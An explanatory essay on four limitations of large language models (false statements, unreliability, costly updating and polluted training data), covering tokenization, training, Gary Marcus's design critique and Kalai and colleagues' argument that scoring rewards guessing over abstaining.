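# Four limitations of large language models: false statements, unreliability, costly updating and contaminated training data

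## How a language model is built, and the four complaints against it

A large language model, or "model" for short, is a neural network that developers train first to predict the next piece of text and then to answer questions and act on requests. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are products built on such models. Almost a billion people use general-purpose AI systems such as these, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts wrote for policymakers.

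Critics make four complaints about large language models: they state falsehoods, they behave unreliably, they are expensive to keep up to date, and they get worse when trained on polluted text, much of it written by other models. The scientist and author Gary Marcus had raised the first three in *Is ChatGPT Really a “Code Red” for Google Search?* by the end of December 2022, a month after ChatGPT's release. These complaints are easier to judge if you know how a model gets from a question to an answer.

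### From a question to an answer

The *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) use the unfinished sentence "The capital of Germany is" as an example of text for a model to continue. A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, Liu (2026) gives the example of "unbelievable", which is made up of the tokens "un", "believ" and "able". Developers fix the vocabulary, the list of all possible tokens, before they train the model.

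The network takes this sequence of tokens and computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Liu writes the model as a function p_θ that maps any finite sequence of tokens to a probability distribution over the vocabulary, where θ stands for the numbers inside the network. The network weighs how much each earlier token affects the others, so it treats "bank" differently after "river" than after "savings". Suppose that for the sentence about Germany it gives "Berlin" a probability of 0.95 and spreads the remaining 0.05 over thousands of other tokens.

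The software that runs the model then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, a step called sampling. Here it draws "Berlin" nineteen times in twenty. A setting called temperature controls how often less likely tokens are drawn. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. With T at 0.5, probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the most likely token.

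*Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes how the model adds the drawn token to the end of the text and repeats the step on the longer text. An answer of a hundred tokens therefore takes a hundred rounds, and its probability is the product of the probabilities from each round. A wrong token drawn early stays in the text and influences everything after it. The procedure itself never checks whether the sentence is true.

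People disagree about how much it matters that a language model produces one word at a time. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, warn against reading too much into it, since any human speaker does the same.

### Pretraining and post-training

The model gives "Berlin" a high probability because of its weights (also called parameters), the numbers that θ stands for. GPT-3, a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT, has 175 billion weights, according to *Words as Difference Makers* (2026).

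Developers set the weights in pretraining, the costly first stage, in which the network learns from a large body of text. The training program gives the network a stretch of a document, compares the network's probabilities with the actual next token, and adjusts the weights slightly to raise that token's probability. The program tries to minimize the cross-entropy loss, which *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) takes as the objective of pretraining. For a single prediction the loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave the correct next token. If the correct token is "Berlin" and the model gave it a probability of 0.95, the loss is about 0.05 (with natural logarithms). At a probability of 0.01, the loss is about 4.6 and the adjustment is larger.

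This formula has no term for truth. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that the documents carry no labels marking statements as true or false. The network learns only what fluent text tends to look like. Much fluent text is true, so the weights still end up holding a great deal of knowledge. That knowledge is spread across many weights rather than stored as a list of entries, so no single weight holds the fact about Berlin.

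Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. If that text is a question, the model may well add more questions, as in a quiz, instead of answering. Post-training then changes the same weights to shape how the model answers. Türkoğlu (2026) describes the usual steps in *Large Language Models*. Developers first train the model on requests paired with good answers. Then people rank several of the model's answers to the same request, and a second network learns to predict those rankings. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the model so that its answers score higher with the second network. Developers also reward answers that a program verifies as correct, for instance in mathematics, and have used this method to train models to write out intermediate steps before the final answer.

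During post-training, a model can also learn to abstain, or decline to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". But people rank answers by which they like better, and Türkoğlu cautions that matching human preferences does not establish truthfulness.

In the GPT-3 generation, pretraining took 3,640 petaflop/s-days of computation, while the two post-training steps that turned the same kind of model into an assistant took about 65, according to figures Türkoğlu collects. Those figures are now out of date. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation while the model answers, and it puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. What post-training adds is less settled. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token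 Distributions* starts from the view that it mostly raises the chance of a useful answer on the first try, and that most of the underlying ability comes from pretraining.

### Retrieval, tools and agents

Once post-training ends, the weights normally stay fixed until the developers train again. Every model therefore has a knowledge cutoff, a date after which its training data contains little or no text. Anything newer has to reach the model through its prompt.

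Retrieval does this by fetching documents, often by web search, and placing them in the prompt before the model answers. Liu describes how this works when the model itself starts the search. Say a user asks who the prime minister of the United Kingdom is. The model generates a search request in a fixed format. The software around the model, called the harness, recognises the format, runs the search and adds the results to the model's input. The model then continues generating tokens. Because its input now includes a recent news page, the current prime minister's name should get a much higher probability than it would have otherwise.

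The prediction procedure is the same, but it now works on different text. If the search returns the wrong page, or the model misreads the right one, the answer can still be false.

The same loop can run a calculator, a browser or a program the model has just written. An agent is a model that uses such tools to carry out a task over many steps. Liu gives the popular definition as agent = model + harness. The distinction matters for the four complaints because a product may not share every fault of the bare model. Liu notes that frontier models now ship inside harnesses with web search and code execution, whereas the ChatGPT of December 2022 answered from its weights alone.

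### The four complaints

The most familiar complaint is that language models make false statements. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, for Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. Such an answer is usually called a hallucination, a plausible statement that is false or that the source it cites does not support. Not every definition includes unsupported statements. OpenAI counts only plausible but false statements, while Türkoğlu also counts claims that go beyond the evidence supplied to the model. A summary that adds a true detail missing from the original document is a hallucination under Türkoğlu's definition but not under OpenAI's, so two published hallucination rates may not measure the same thing.

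Many people object to the word "hallucination". In people, a hallucination is a false perception, but a language model that invents a birthday has perceived nothing. The computer scientist Mary Shaw objects that the term humanises software and passes off plain errors as quirks. Hicks, Humphries and Slater, writing in *Ethics and Information Technology*, prefer "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech produced without concern for whether it is true. Other critics prefer "confabulation", the clinical term for producing false memories without meaning to deceive. That is arguably closer to what happens, although it too borrows from human psychology. "Hallucination" remains in common use, and *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) quotes a dictionary entry for it.

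Unreliability is a separate complaint, because a system can have a good average and still fail without warning. Reliability is how consistently a system succeeds over repeated runs, reworded requests and long tasks. Suppose a model is asked to add up a column of expenses, and its possible correct answers have a combined probability of 0.8. One run in five will then fail, even with identical wording, and a user would not learn this from one success. Setting the temperature to zero removes most of the randomness, but a small change of wording still changes every probability. In December 2022 Marcus asked YouChat, a chatbot designed for search, about an opinion poll. It gave him figures that he judged to be made up, then different ones when he tried again.

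The third complaint is that language models are slow and expensive to update. Marcus contrasted them with databases, where a phone number can be corrected in a moment, and said that language models typically needed full retraining, which sometimes took weeks or months. Stanford HAI's *How do we fix and update large language models*, from early 2023, reports that a programmer can find the faulty line in ordinary software, but nobody knows which of a model's billions of weights to change when it gets a fact wrong. In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tested Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release, according to Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025). The model's pretraining data ran only through 2024, and without an internet connection its replies denied that the year was 2025 and accused him of trickery. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to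 accept the year 2025* reports that it gave the correct date once it had live information. The example partly supports the complaint, because the weights were out of date, but it also shows that an internet connection can be enough to correct an answer.

The last complaint is about contaminated training data. Even ordinary training text contains errors and half-truths, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, and people can add more on purpose. A team at the University of Gothenburg invented an eye disease called bixonimania and wrote it up under an author from a nonexistent university, with thanks to a professor at Starfleet Academy. Some chatbots then described the disease as real. Such a fake can reach a chatbot through its training text or through a web search, and the two call for different remedies. Models also add errors of their own. In May 2026, Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong,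 more confidently than ever* reported that the New York Times had found several confabulated or misattributed quotations in a book about AI and truth. If developers train a later model on that book, its training text will include an earlier model's inventions. Marcus warned of this problem more broadly, using the phrase "sewers of lies" in the subtitle of his Communications of the ACM essay on search, *What Google Should Really Be Worried About*.

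Writers often call this last problem "data contamination", but Türkoğlu uses the phrase for test material that has ended up in the training data, which is better called test leakage. If a model has been trained on an exam's questions and answers, its score on that exam is a poor guide to how it would do on new questions. Test leakage therefore makes a model look better than it is, whereas polluted training data can make it worse. Removing every falsehood from the training text would not solve test leakage, because the leaked answers may be accurate.

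### Three positions and the questions between them

Marcus argues that the faults follow from the design, because a text predictor learns which words go together and keeps no organised record of facts. Kalai and colleagues blame false statements on how developers train and score models, since the usual tests reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. Others, including the blogger Scott Alexander, reply that the models keep getting better, and defenders of the technology add that search and human review can catch many of the remaining errors. In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus summarises Alexander's case and then answers it.

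These views can all be true, since a model's design can make errors likely and bad scoring can make them worse even as the fault shrinks. But they lead to different expectations, including about whether falsehoods can ever stop. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, claim to prove that no model can be free of hallucinations, while OpenAI argues that hallucinations are avoidable because a model can abstain. Abstaining is only useful if models can tell what they do not know, which experiments have to test. Experiments are also needed to measure how often current models state falsehoods, with and without a search tool.

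The disagreement about reliability is over whether a model that succeeds once will succeed again, and whether it can solve problems unlike those in its training data. Marcus's account implies that models will have particular trouble with unfamiliar problems, so steady improvement on them would be evidence against it. The disagreement about updating is over whether adding new documents to the prompt can replace retraining. Training data raises two questions that need separate evidence. The first is whether text written by models makes later models worse even when it is accurate, and the second is how much damage false or low-quality text does, whoever wrote it.

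## Marcus's argument that the faults come from the design

Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, formed his view of neural networks more than twenty years before ChatGPT. He was arguing against eliminative connectionism, a theory in psychology which held that networks of simple units could explain human thought without rules or symbols. In *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (1998), he tested such networks on copying a number, a task that people find trivial.

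### The network that could copy only even numbers

The numbers were in binary, which uses only the digits 0 and 1, so even numbers ended in 0 and odd numbers in 1. The network had ten input units, one for each digit, ten hidden units in the middle and ten output units. When Marcus trained it on all 1,024 ten-digit patterns, it learned to copy every one. He then trained it on even numbers alone and gave it ten ones, and it returned nine ones and a zero.

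In *Deep Learning* (2018), Marcus retells the experiment with smaller numbers, and the network outputs 14 when given 15. It could copy some even numbers that were not in its training data, so it had done more than memorise. Marcus varied the number of hidden units, the number of hidden layers, the learning rate and the order of the examples, but the network still failed on odd numbers.

In *Relations between Variables*, a chapter of his book *The Algebraic Mind*, Marcus (2003) gives a four-digit version of the puzzle. The examples are 1010, 0100, 1110 and 0000, each paired with itself, and the question is what goes with 1111. The people he asked said 1111, but 1110 fits the examples equally well because the last digit was always 0. Marcus accepts that the network's answer is a reasonable inference from its data, but objects that people infer something else.

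The failure comes from the rule that changes the weights during training, called backpropagation. For the weight on the connection from a unit *a* to an output unit, the rule is:

change in weight = learning rate × error signal × activation of *a*

error signal = (target − output) × output × (1 − output)

The activation is the number that a unit passes on, and the learning rate is a constant that sets the size of each step.

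The last input digit is 0 in every training example. The change to each weight leading out of it is multiplied by that 0, so even after thousands of examples those weights keep their random starting values.

The target for the last output digit, however, is always 0. Suppose that early in training the unit produces 0.6. The error signal is (0 − 0.6) × 0.6 × 0.4, or −0.144. With a learning rate of 0.5 and a hidden unit whose activation is 1, the weight between them falls by 0.072. Every example pushes these weights down further, until the unit produces almost exactly 0 whatever the input. The formula for one output unit doesn't include the other nine, so the tenth is unaffected when the others learn to copy. When a 1 appears in the last input position, it passes through untrained weights to an output unit that has learned to produce almost exactly 0.

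According to Marcus, extra hidden layers give each output unit richer combinations of digits to work with, but they do not help because each unit still learns independently of the others.

People have far more experience than a small network, so Marcus tested whether earlier training would help. He first trained a network to copy all the numbers, odd ones included, so that every unit had been in use. He then trained the same network to reverse the digits, again with even numbers only, and it failed to reverse odd ones.

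In another experiment, closer to a modern language model, he trained a network to predict the next word in sentences such as "a rose is a rose" and "a tulip is a tulip", then gave it "a blicket is a". The network never produced "blicket". In some runs it produced "rose" or "tulip", and in others it predicted no word strongly. Each word had its own unit, and the unit for "blicket" had received no training.

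### Interpolation and extrapolation

Marcus turned these results into a general claim by defining a "training space". A new case lies inside this space if each of its features appeared somewhere in the training examples, even if the combination is new. If the only examples are 101 and 011, then 111 is inside, because each position has held a 1 before. An odd number lies outside the training space of a network trained only on even ones. Marcus claimed that the networks of the time could generalise inside the space (interpolation) but not outside it (extrapolation).

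Whether a case falls outside the training range depends on how the designer turns it into numbers, and most replies to Marcus start from this point. *Extrapolation in NLP* (2018) repeated the copying task with five-digit numbers. A simple network failed as before, but a convolutional network, which applies the same few weights at every position, copied odd numbers and numbers of any length. *Generalizing Outside the Training Set* (2020) shows that a network cannot extend such a rule to new items if each item has its own unit, but can partly do so if items share units. The comparison with people may also be less fair than it looks. *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap* (2021) points out that people find the task easy because they can see which output digit belongs with which input digit, information the network is not given.

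Marcus had anticipated part of this. Reviewers of his paper suggested a device that passes one digit at a time through a single copying unit. He agreed that it would copy any number, but said it was the rule "copy each digit until none are left", built out of network parts. *Relations between Variables* goes further and rejects the claim that no network can represent a rule. A network with one unit for the whole number, instead of one for each digit, can hardly avoid learning a rule. Marcus therefore asks whether the learning procedure finds the rule or the designer builds it in.

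Marcus's explanation of why the 1998 network failed does not carry over directly to today's language models. A tokenizer would probably split "blicket" into pieces already in its vocabulary, so the word would fall inside the training space as Marcus defines it. The transformer, the type of network behind current language models, also applies the same weights at every position in the text.

The more general observation that a network can match its examples without learning the rule behind them may carry over. *Neural Arithmetic Logic Units* (2018) describes networks trained to reproduce numbers between −5 and 5. Their errors rose steeply outside that range, even though many of the networks could in principle have represented the rule. Small networks still have this problem. According to *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026), a network trained on one stretch of a sine curve goes wrong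 beyond it, and no known method guarantees extrapolation. An identical network kept its relative error below 1 percent when its inputs were sin *x* and cos *x* instead of *x*, although those inputs more or less contain the answer.

In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), Marcus calls the uneven extension of universal rules "a central obstacle to progress". In *Generative AI as Shakespearean tragedy* (2024), he says that language models inherited the weaknesses of earlier networks. He explains the connection in an interview with Hoffmann, *‘Not on the Best Path’*. He says that language models are extremely good at approximating how people use language, but that approximating a function is different from learning it. He contrasts the abstract meaning of "even number" with a list of all the even numbers, and he thinks that neural networks work only with the list. The 1998 result could not establish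 this on its own. His evidence from modern systems was a paper by six Apple researchers.

### "Not databases"

Marcus's December 2022 essay on ChatGPT and Google applies the same reasoning to facts. A traditional search engine contains an index that connects keywords to web addresses, but language models, he writes, "are not databases". They learn how bits of text relate to one another, then paraphrase and join those bits, sometimes combining ones that do not belong together.

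He asked YouChat for an early-2000s British comedy film about orthodox Jews, and it gave him *A Mighty Wind*. It correctly named Christopher Guest as the director and 2003 as the year, but the film is neither British nor about orthodox Jews.

His best example is about himself. A friend used Neeva, a search engine with a language model attached, to ask about Marcus's views. Marcus judged the biography it produced to be about 90 percent correct, but it also said that he, a well-known sceptic, had predicted that AI would provide 90 percent of jobs within a few years. The answer linked to an article about a 2017 conference in Beijing where Marcus had spoken. Another speaker, the Chinese researcher Feiyue Wang, had made the prediction in his opening keynote.

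A database could store the remark as a row with three entries: the speaker (Wang), the claim (90 percent of jobs) and the event (Beijing, 2017). A search for rows with Marcus as the speaker would not return it. A language model has no such row, only training on an article in which both names and the prediction appear close together. When it writes a paragraph on Marcus's views about AI, a striking claim from that article is a likely continuation, and no separate step ties the claim to the person who made it.

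This is Marcus's interpretation of the error, and nobody examined Neeva's system to confirm it. A network that weighs each earlier word against the others can learn to track who said what and then attribute remarks correctly. The example shows that a model can lose the link between speaker and remark, but not that it has no such link, or how often a 2026 model loses it. A database can also contain errors, since someone may have entered Wang's remark in the wrong row, but a person can find that row and correct it.

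Marcus's complaint about updating rests on the same contrast. His example was that ChatGPT did not know who owned Twitter. In the same essay, he praised Perplexity and You.com for combining a language model with a search engine, which he thought might allow faster updates without full retraining, though he found the results too unreliable to depend on. His objection therefore applies to models that answer from their weights alone, and less clearly to the products most people use now.

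### Cheap falsehoods on the web

In February 2023 Marcus also warned about what happens to false text once it is published. His essay in Communications of the ACM (2023) describes a ring of fake websites alleging that the actress Mayim Bialek sold cannabis gummies. Many of the sites were still up eleven months after she denied it in March 2022. Such sites earn money from advertising. They also link to one another, and because search engines rank sites partly by the links they receive, a large enough ring can raise its own position in the results. People used to write this material by hand, but language models can produce it almost for free, and the sites' owners do not mind errors.

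Marcus did not know whether a language model had written any of the Bialek sites, and most of them dated from before ChatGPT. He said he had repeatedly asked Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, how much of the misinformation Meta removed came from language models. LeCun never answered, and Marcus took the silence as a sign of a problem, which is weak evidence. He had better examples later in 2023. *The Imminent Enshittification of the Internet* describes a false answer that Google's chatbot Bard had picked up from ChatGPT, and cites a count by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, of 421 unreliable sites running with little or no human oversight. Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis called machines repeating each other's mistakes the "echo chamber effect".

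This warning does not depend on the argument about design, because a model with perfect knowledge could still write a fake gummy advertisement if someone asked it to. If Marcus is right, the design also produces falsehoods that nobody intended, and later models may find these through search or learn them in training.

### World models and the order not to hallucinate

A world model is an internal record of things, their properties and their relations that a system can update and consult. In a puzzle where a man must ferry passengers across a river in a small boat, a system with a world model would record which bank each passenger is on, and it could reject any step that moved someone who had already crossed. Marcus told Hoffmann that language models do not really have a representation of a man, a woman or a boat. Their solutions therefore resemble the usual answer to such puzzles but include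 absurd steps.

He gives the same explanation for why models fail to follow instructions. Writing "don't hallucinate" in the prompt may make "I don't know" a more likely answer. But to follow the instruction reliably, the model would have to check each sentence against a record of what is true before producing it, and Marcus says it has no such record. Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* reports that he repeated the point on stage in December 2025, saying that developers tell models not to hallucinate "and they hallucinate anyway".

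However, a model might disobey because it has no record of the facts, or because it has a usable record but post-training rewarded it for answering confidently. Kalai and colleagues favour the second kind of explanation. An invented birthday looks the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires experiments that test whether a model can recognise its own errors.

Marcus has said he would be impressed by a system that passed his "comprehension challenge", which he has proposed since 2014. The system would watch a new film and answer questions about why the characters act as they do, or why a line is funny. He told Hoffmann that language models might sometimes get such questions more or less right, but far less reliably than an average person.

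### The argument in steps

Put in order, the case runs as follows.

1. Pretraining teaches a network which pieces of text tend to go together, and nothing in the procedure checks whether a statement is true.
2. A network that learns this way does well on cases close to its training data and badly on cases far from it.
3. A language model has no world model, so it has nothing to check a sentence against.
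4. A system with nothing to check against cannot reliably avoid falsehoods, even when its developers tell it to.
5. More data, larger networks and more training of the same kind will not change this.

Conclusion: false statements and unreliable behaviour will continue until developers change the design.

Hardly anyone disputes the description of pretraining, which follows from the formula for the loss. But it covers only the first stage of training. In post-training, developers reward some answers because a program has verified them.

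Researchers can test the claim about unfamiliar cases if they can find problems unlike anything in the training data, which is hard when companies keep that data private. They can test the claim about world models by setting tasks that require keeping track of a changing situation, or by searching the network's internal activity for a record of that situation. But "no world model" is an absolute claim, and a partial record could explain many of the same failures. Even a missing record may not make falsehoods unavoidable, because a system that knows little could still avoid many of them by often declining to answer.

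The claim that more training will not help is the easiest to test, because every new generation of models provides new evidence. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games that are new to the models. Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026) reports that the best score was 0.5 percent when the test came out in March 2026 and 81.2 percent in November, both with the same minimal software around the model. This rise is hard to reconcile with the idea that models fail whenever a problem is new. Marcus can still argue, as he does, that developers no longer merely enlarge their models.

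### Neurosymbolic systems

Marcus's remedy is a neurosymbolic system, which joins a neural network to explicit rules, code or databases. He argues in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025) that neural networks are good at learning but weak at generalising, and that symbolic systems are the opposite. In the copying task, for example, a computer's copy instruction works on any pattern of digits, including one the machine has never processed, but a programmer has to write the instruction. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (2026), Belle and Marcus call the combination the most promising path to systems that can both recognise patterns and reason robustly.

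On 31 March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the code of Claude Code, its programming assistant. The leak contained the harness, which is the software around the model, but not the model itself. Marcus regards this code as his best evidence. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he points to a central file of 3,167 lines, much of it a long series of if-then rules with 486 branch points. He describes this as classical symbolic AI and as "massive vindication" for himself. According to Infobae, researchers in Abu Dhabi and London estimated that 98.4 percent of the code is infrastructure around a simple loop in which the model requests an action and the program carries it out.

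Lines of code are a poor measure of what makes a system work, but there is better evidence that rules help. In August 2024 OpenAI wanted a model to answer in an exact format. Training alone got it to 93 percent on the company's test, and adding a programmed rule that blocked any departure from the format got it to 100 percent. The choice of harness also greatly changes scores on ARC-AGI-3. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 63.9 percent with the minimal harness and 99.1 percent with one adapted to its own memory features. But better models raised the best score with the minimal harness by about 80 points in eight months. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said in July 2026 that his team deletes instructions and code with each new model, and that most of what remains, apart from the visual interface, deals with security, permissions and automatic checks.

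Rules of this kind are of limited use against false statements. A payment program can refuse every refund above 500 dollars, whatever the model writes. A format rule can ensure that the field for a person's birthday contains a date, but not that the date is right. Checking the date requires a source of facts, such as the organised knowledge Marcus calls for. He acknowledges this limit in his post on Claude Code, where he calls neurosymbolic design only the starting point, with better knowledge, reasoning and world models still to come.

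Marcus was harsher in an interview that the Spanish science communicator Gustavo Entrala published on 7 November 2026. He said that companies had been surrounding their models with traditional programming since late 2023 and would not admit it. He called the additions "patches" and said that the field had to start from scratch. Infobae's columnist rejects the claim that the companies hid this, because OpenAI and Anthropic have published articles on how they build harnesses, though they call the work software engineering and avoid the word "symbolic".

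Marcus called Claude Code a vindication in April and called such additions patches in November. These statements are in some tension, but they are consistent if he thinks that rules around a network are useful but not enough. However, if any program around a model makes it neurosymbolic, then almost every current product qualifies, and he can credit successes to the rules and blame failures on the network. Future results could refute only his more specific claim, that trustworthy systems need an explicit world model.

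Marcus has written little about this in his recent newsletter posts. Those from October and early November 2026 are mostly about markets, companies and the harm that AI does. He has never called the models useless. In May 2025, The Star's *Generative AI's most prominent sceptic doubles down* (2025) quoted him as saying they were very useful for coding and brainstorming.

### Critics with other reasons

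Other critics blame the design without relying on experiments like the one from 1998. In 2021 the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two co-authors published *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. "Stochastic" means random according to probabilities, and their "parrot" is a system that strings together forms of language by how likely they are to occur together, without reference to meaning. They argue that meaning depends on what a speaker intends to communicate, and that a body of text contains only the words. This objection would hold even if networks extrapolated perfectly, because a machine could copy every odd number without understanding what a number is. The paper also covered environmental harm and bias, and Marcus credits Gebru and others with rightly raising the problem of bias. He has also borrowed the parrot phrase. The part of the argument that assumes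 models learn only from text has weakened since 2021, because developers now also train them on images and on the results of running code.

In their 2024 article *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Hicks, Humphries and Slater argue that ChatGPT is indifferent to the truth, unlike a liar, who keeps track of the truth in order to hide it. Their reason is that ChatGPT's purpose is to produce text that sounds human, and the same process produces its true and false statements. A falling error rate would count against Marcus's argument but not theirs, since someone who does not care about the truth can still be right most of the time. Post-training is a greater difficulty for their view. When developers reward a model only for answers that a program has verified, as they do in mathematics, they select for correctness, and "indifferent to the truth" describes the result less naturally. Whether the description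 fits elsewhere depends on what the developers reward.

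## The argument that training and scoring reward guessing

Marcus treats an invented fact as a sign that a language model has no record of facts to check. Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang of OpenAI and Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech instead attribute such errors to how developers train models and how tests award points. They first published this argument in September 2025, and *Nature* published the peer-reviewed version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, in April 2026. In it, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) call hallucination an unintended result of training and scoring "rather than an inherent LLM deficiency".

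They argue that pretraining leads to false statements even when every sentence in the training text is true. Post-training could remove many of these by teaching the model to abstain, but most tests that developers use to compare models give no points for "I don't know".

### From judging statements to making them

The argument starts with judging whether a statement is valid, which is an easier task than writing. A language model can do this without further training, because it gives every text a probability. Texts above a chosen cut-off count as valid and the rest as errors. A model that wrote only valid statements, in roughly the proportions of its training text, would give them high probabilities and errors low ones, so it would also be a good judge. So if the training text does not contain enough information to judge which statements are valid, a model that imitates it will write some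 that are not. Computer scientists call this kind of argument a reduction.

To put a number on it, Kalai and colleagues divide all plausible texts into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. They test the judge on a mixture. Half of it consists of valid texts, in the proportions in which they occur in the training distribution, and half consists of errors picked at random. With the cut-off at 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, they prove that

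err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that the model writes an error.
- err_iiv is the share of the mixture that the judge gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid").
- |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors.
- δ is the gap between how often the model writes texts above the cut-off and how often those same texts occur in the training distribution.

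Suppose the question is the birthday of someone who never appears in the training text, and the only valid reply is the correct date. There are 364 wrong dates, so the cut-off is 1/364. A model with no information about the birthday gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365, just below the cut-off, so the judge rejects them all. Its only mistake is rejecting the correct date, which makes up half the mixture, so err_iiv is 0.5. No date lies above the cut-off, so δ is 0. The bound is then 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or about 0.997. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also about 0.997.

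The factor of 2 arises in both kinds of mistake the judge can make. The first is accepting an error. Each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the mixture, but the model writes an accepted one with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice as much. The second is rejecting valid texts. Suppose the rejected texts make up 30 percent of the training distribution, and therefore 15 percent of the mixture. If δ is small, the model must also assign about 30 percent of its probability to texts below the cut-off. Valid texts can account for little of this, because there are only |V| of them and each gets at most 1/|E|, so the rest must be errors.

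The proof therefore needs a small δ, which is a weak form of calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated in this sense if, on the days when she puts the chance of rain above some threshold, her average forecast matches how often it rains. Pretraining tends to produce this match. If the model gave the texts above the cut-off too much or too little total probability, multiplying their probabilities by a suitable number and rescaling the total to one would lower the cross-entropy loss, and training should already have found that change. A small δ does not require knowledge, since a model that gave every text the same probability would have a δ of 0.

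Kalai and colleagues also assume that the training text contains no errors and that every plausible text is either valid or an error. For the version with questions, they assume that the training data contain dialogues with the same mix of questions that users will ask. They call this assumption unrealistic and expect more errors where it fails. The bound is also uninformative when there are few wrong answers. A yes-or-no question has one right answer and one wrong answer, so |V|/|E| is 1 and the bound doesn't rule out an error rate of zero.

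The proof does not depend on the transformer or on predicting one token at a time. A new architecture fitted to the same text in the same way would be subject to the same bound, which counts against the hope that a different architecture alone will end false statements.

However, a model's design can also cause errors. A trigram model, a type common in the 1980s and 1990s, predicts each word from only the two before it. After "She lost it and was completely out of", it uses only "out of", so it can't determine whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow. If half the sentences begin with "She" and half with "He", it gets at least half of them wrong, whatever its training data. Current models have milder problems of this sort. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it replied 2 or 3 each time. The tokenizer splits text into pieces such as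 "EEP", so the model doesn't receive individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to write out intermediate steps, spelled the word letter by letter and got the right answer, 1.

### Birthdays and the singleton rate

Nothing else about a person predicts their birthday, so a model can learn it only from text that states it. Kalai and colleagues call such facts arbitrary. To estimate how many of them a model has missed, they use the singleton rate:

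singleton rate = number of questions answered exactly once in the training data ÷ number of training examples

Suppose the training data state someone's birthday 100 million times. Twenty million of these statements give a birthday that appears only once, perhaps in an obituary, and the other 80 million repeat the birthdays of better-known people. The singleton rate, which is the share of statements that appear only once, is 0.2, so the model should get roughly 20 percent or more of birthdays wrong after pretraining.

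The model may have memorised the birthdays of the 20 million people who appear once, so its errors need not be about them. Their number is used to estimate how many people are missing from the data, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20 percent of the statements in a large sample are about someone who appears only once, then about 20 percent of further statements will be about someone who has not appeared at all, and whose birthday the model has no information about.

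The exact theorem has several corrections. With a probability of at least 99 percent,

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here sr is the singleton rate, N is the number of training examples and |E| is the number of wrong answers to each question. The 2 is there because each question now has two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know". With 364 wrong dates and 100 million examples, the corrections come to about 0.005 and 0.015, so a calibrated model would get at least 18 percent wrong. With only 10,000 examples, the correction for sample size alone would be 0.90, too large for the theorem to guarantee any minimum error rate. Kalai and colleagues also describe a model that comes close to the minimum. It memorises every birthday in its training data and, for everyone else, picks a date at random whenever it answers. With 100 million examples, it would get at most about 20.1 percent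 wrong.

This helps explain why models seldom get a country's capital wrong. Most capitals appear many times in the training text, so their singleton rate is close to zero. Kalai and colleagues report that later experiments by Miao and Kearns largely confirm the relationship between singletons, calibration and hallucination.

The theorem explains invented titles of books and articles less well. Authors and publishers mention real titles repeatedly, so few should be singletons, yet invented references are among the best-known hallucinations. The theorem sets only a minimum error rate, so these errors do not contradict it, but they must have another cause. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the network stores titles badly, and note that it is less reliable than a database filled from the same training text. Marcus similarly complains that language models are not databases.

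### How a model that abstains escapes the bound

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala had already proved a simpler version of the singleton result, without questions or abstentions. Their result applies only to calibrated models.

A model that always replies "I don't know" when asked for the birthday missing from the training data never states a false date, so its error rate is 0. The theorem allows this. If every reply in the training distribution is a date, δ is now 1 because the model never gives one, and the bound becomes 2 × 0.5 − 2/364 − 1, which is below zero.

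A base model tends to be calibrated because pretraining rewards it for matching the training text. After post-training, a model no longer has to match that text, and Kalai and colleagues argue that a model that does not hallucinate should be poorly calibrated in this sense. There is some evidence that post-training worsens calibration. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 showed that the base model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy well, and that the match was worse after reinforcement learning.

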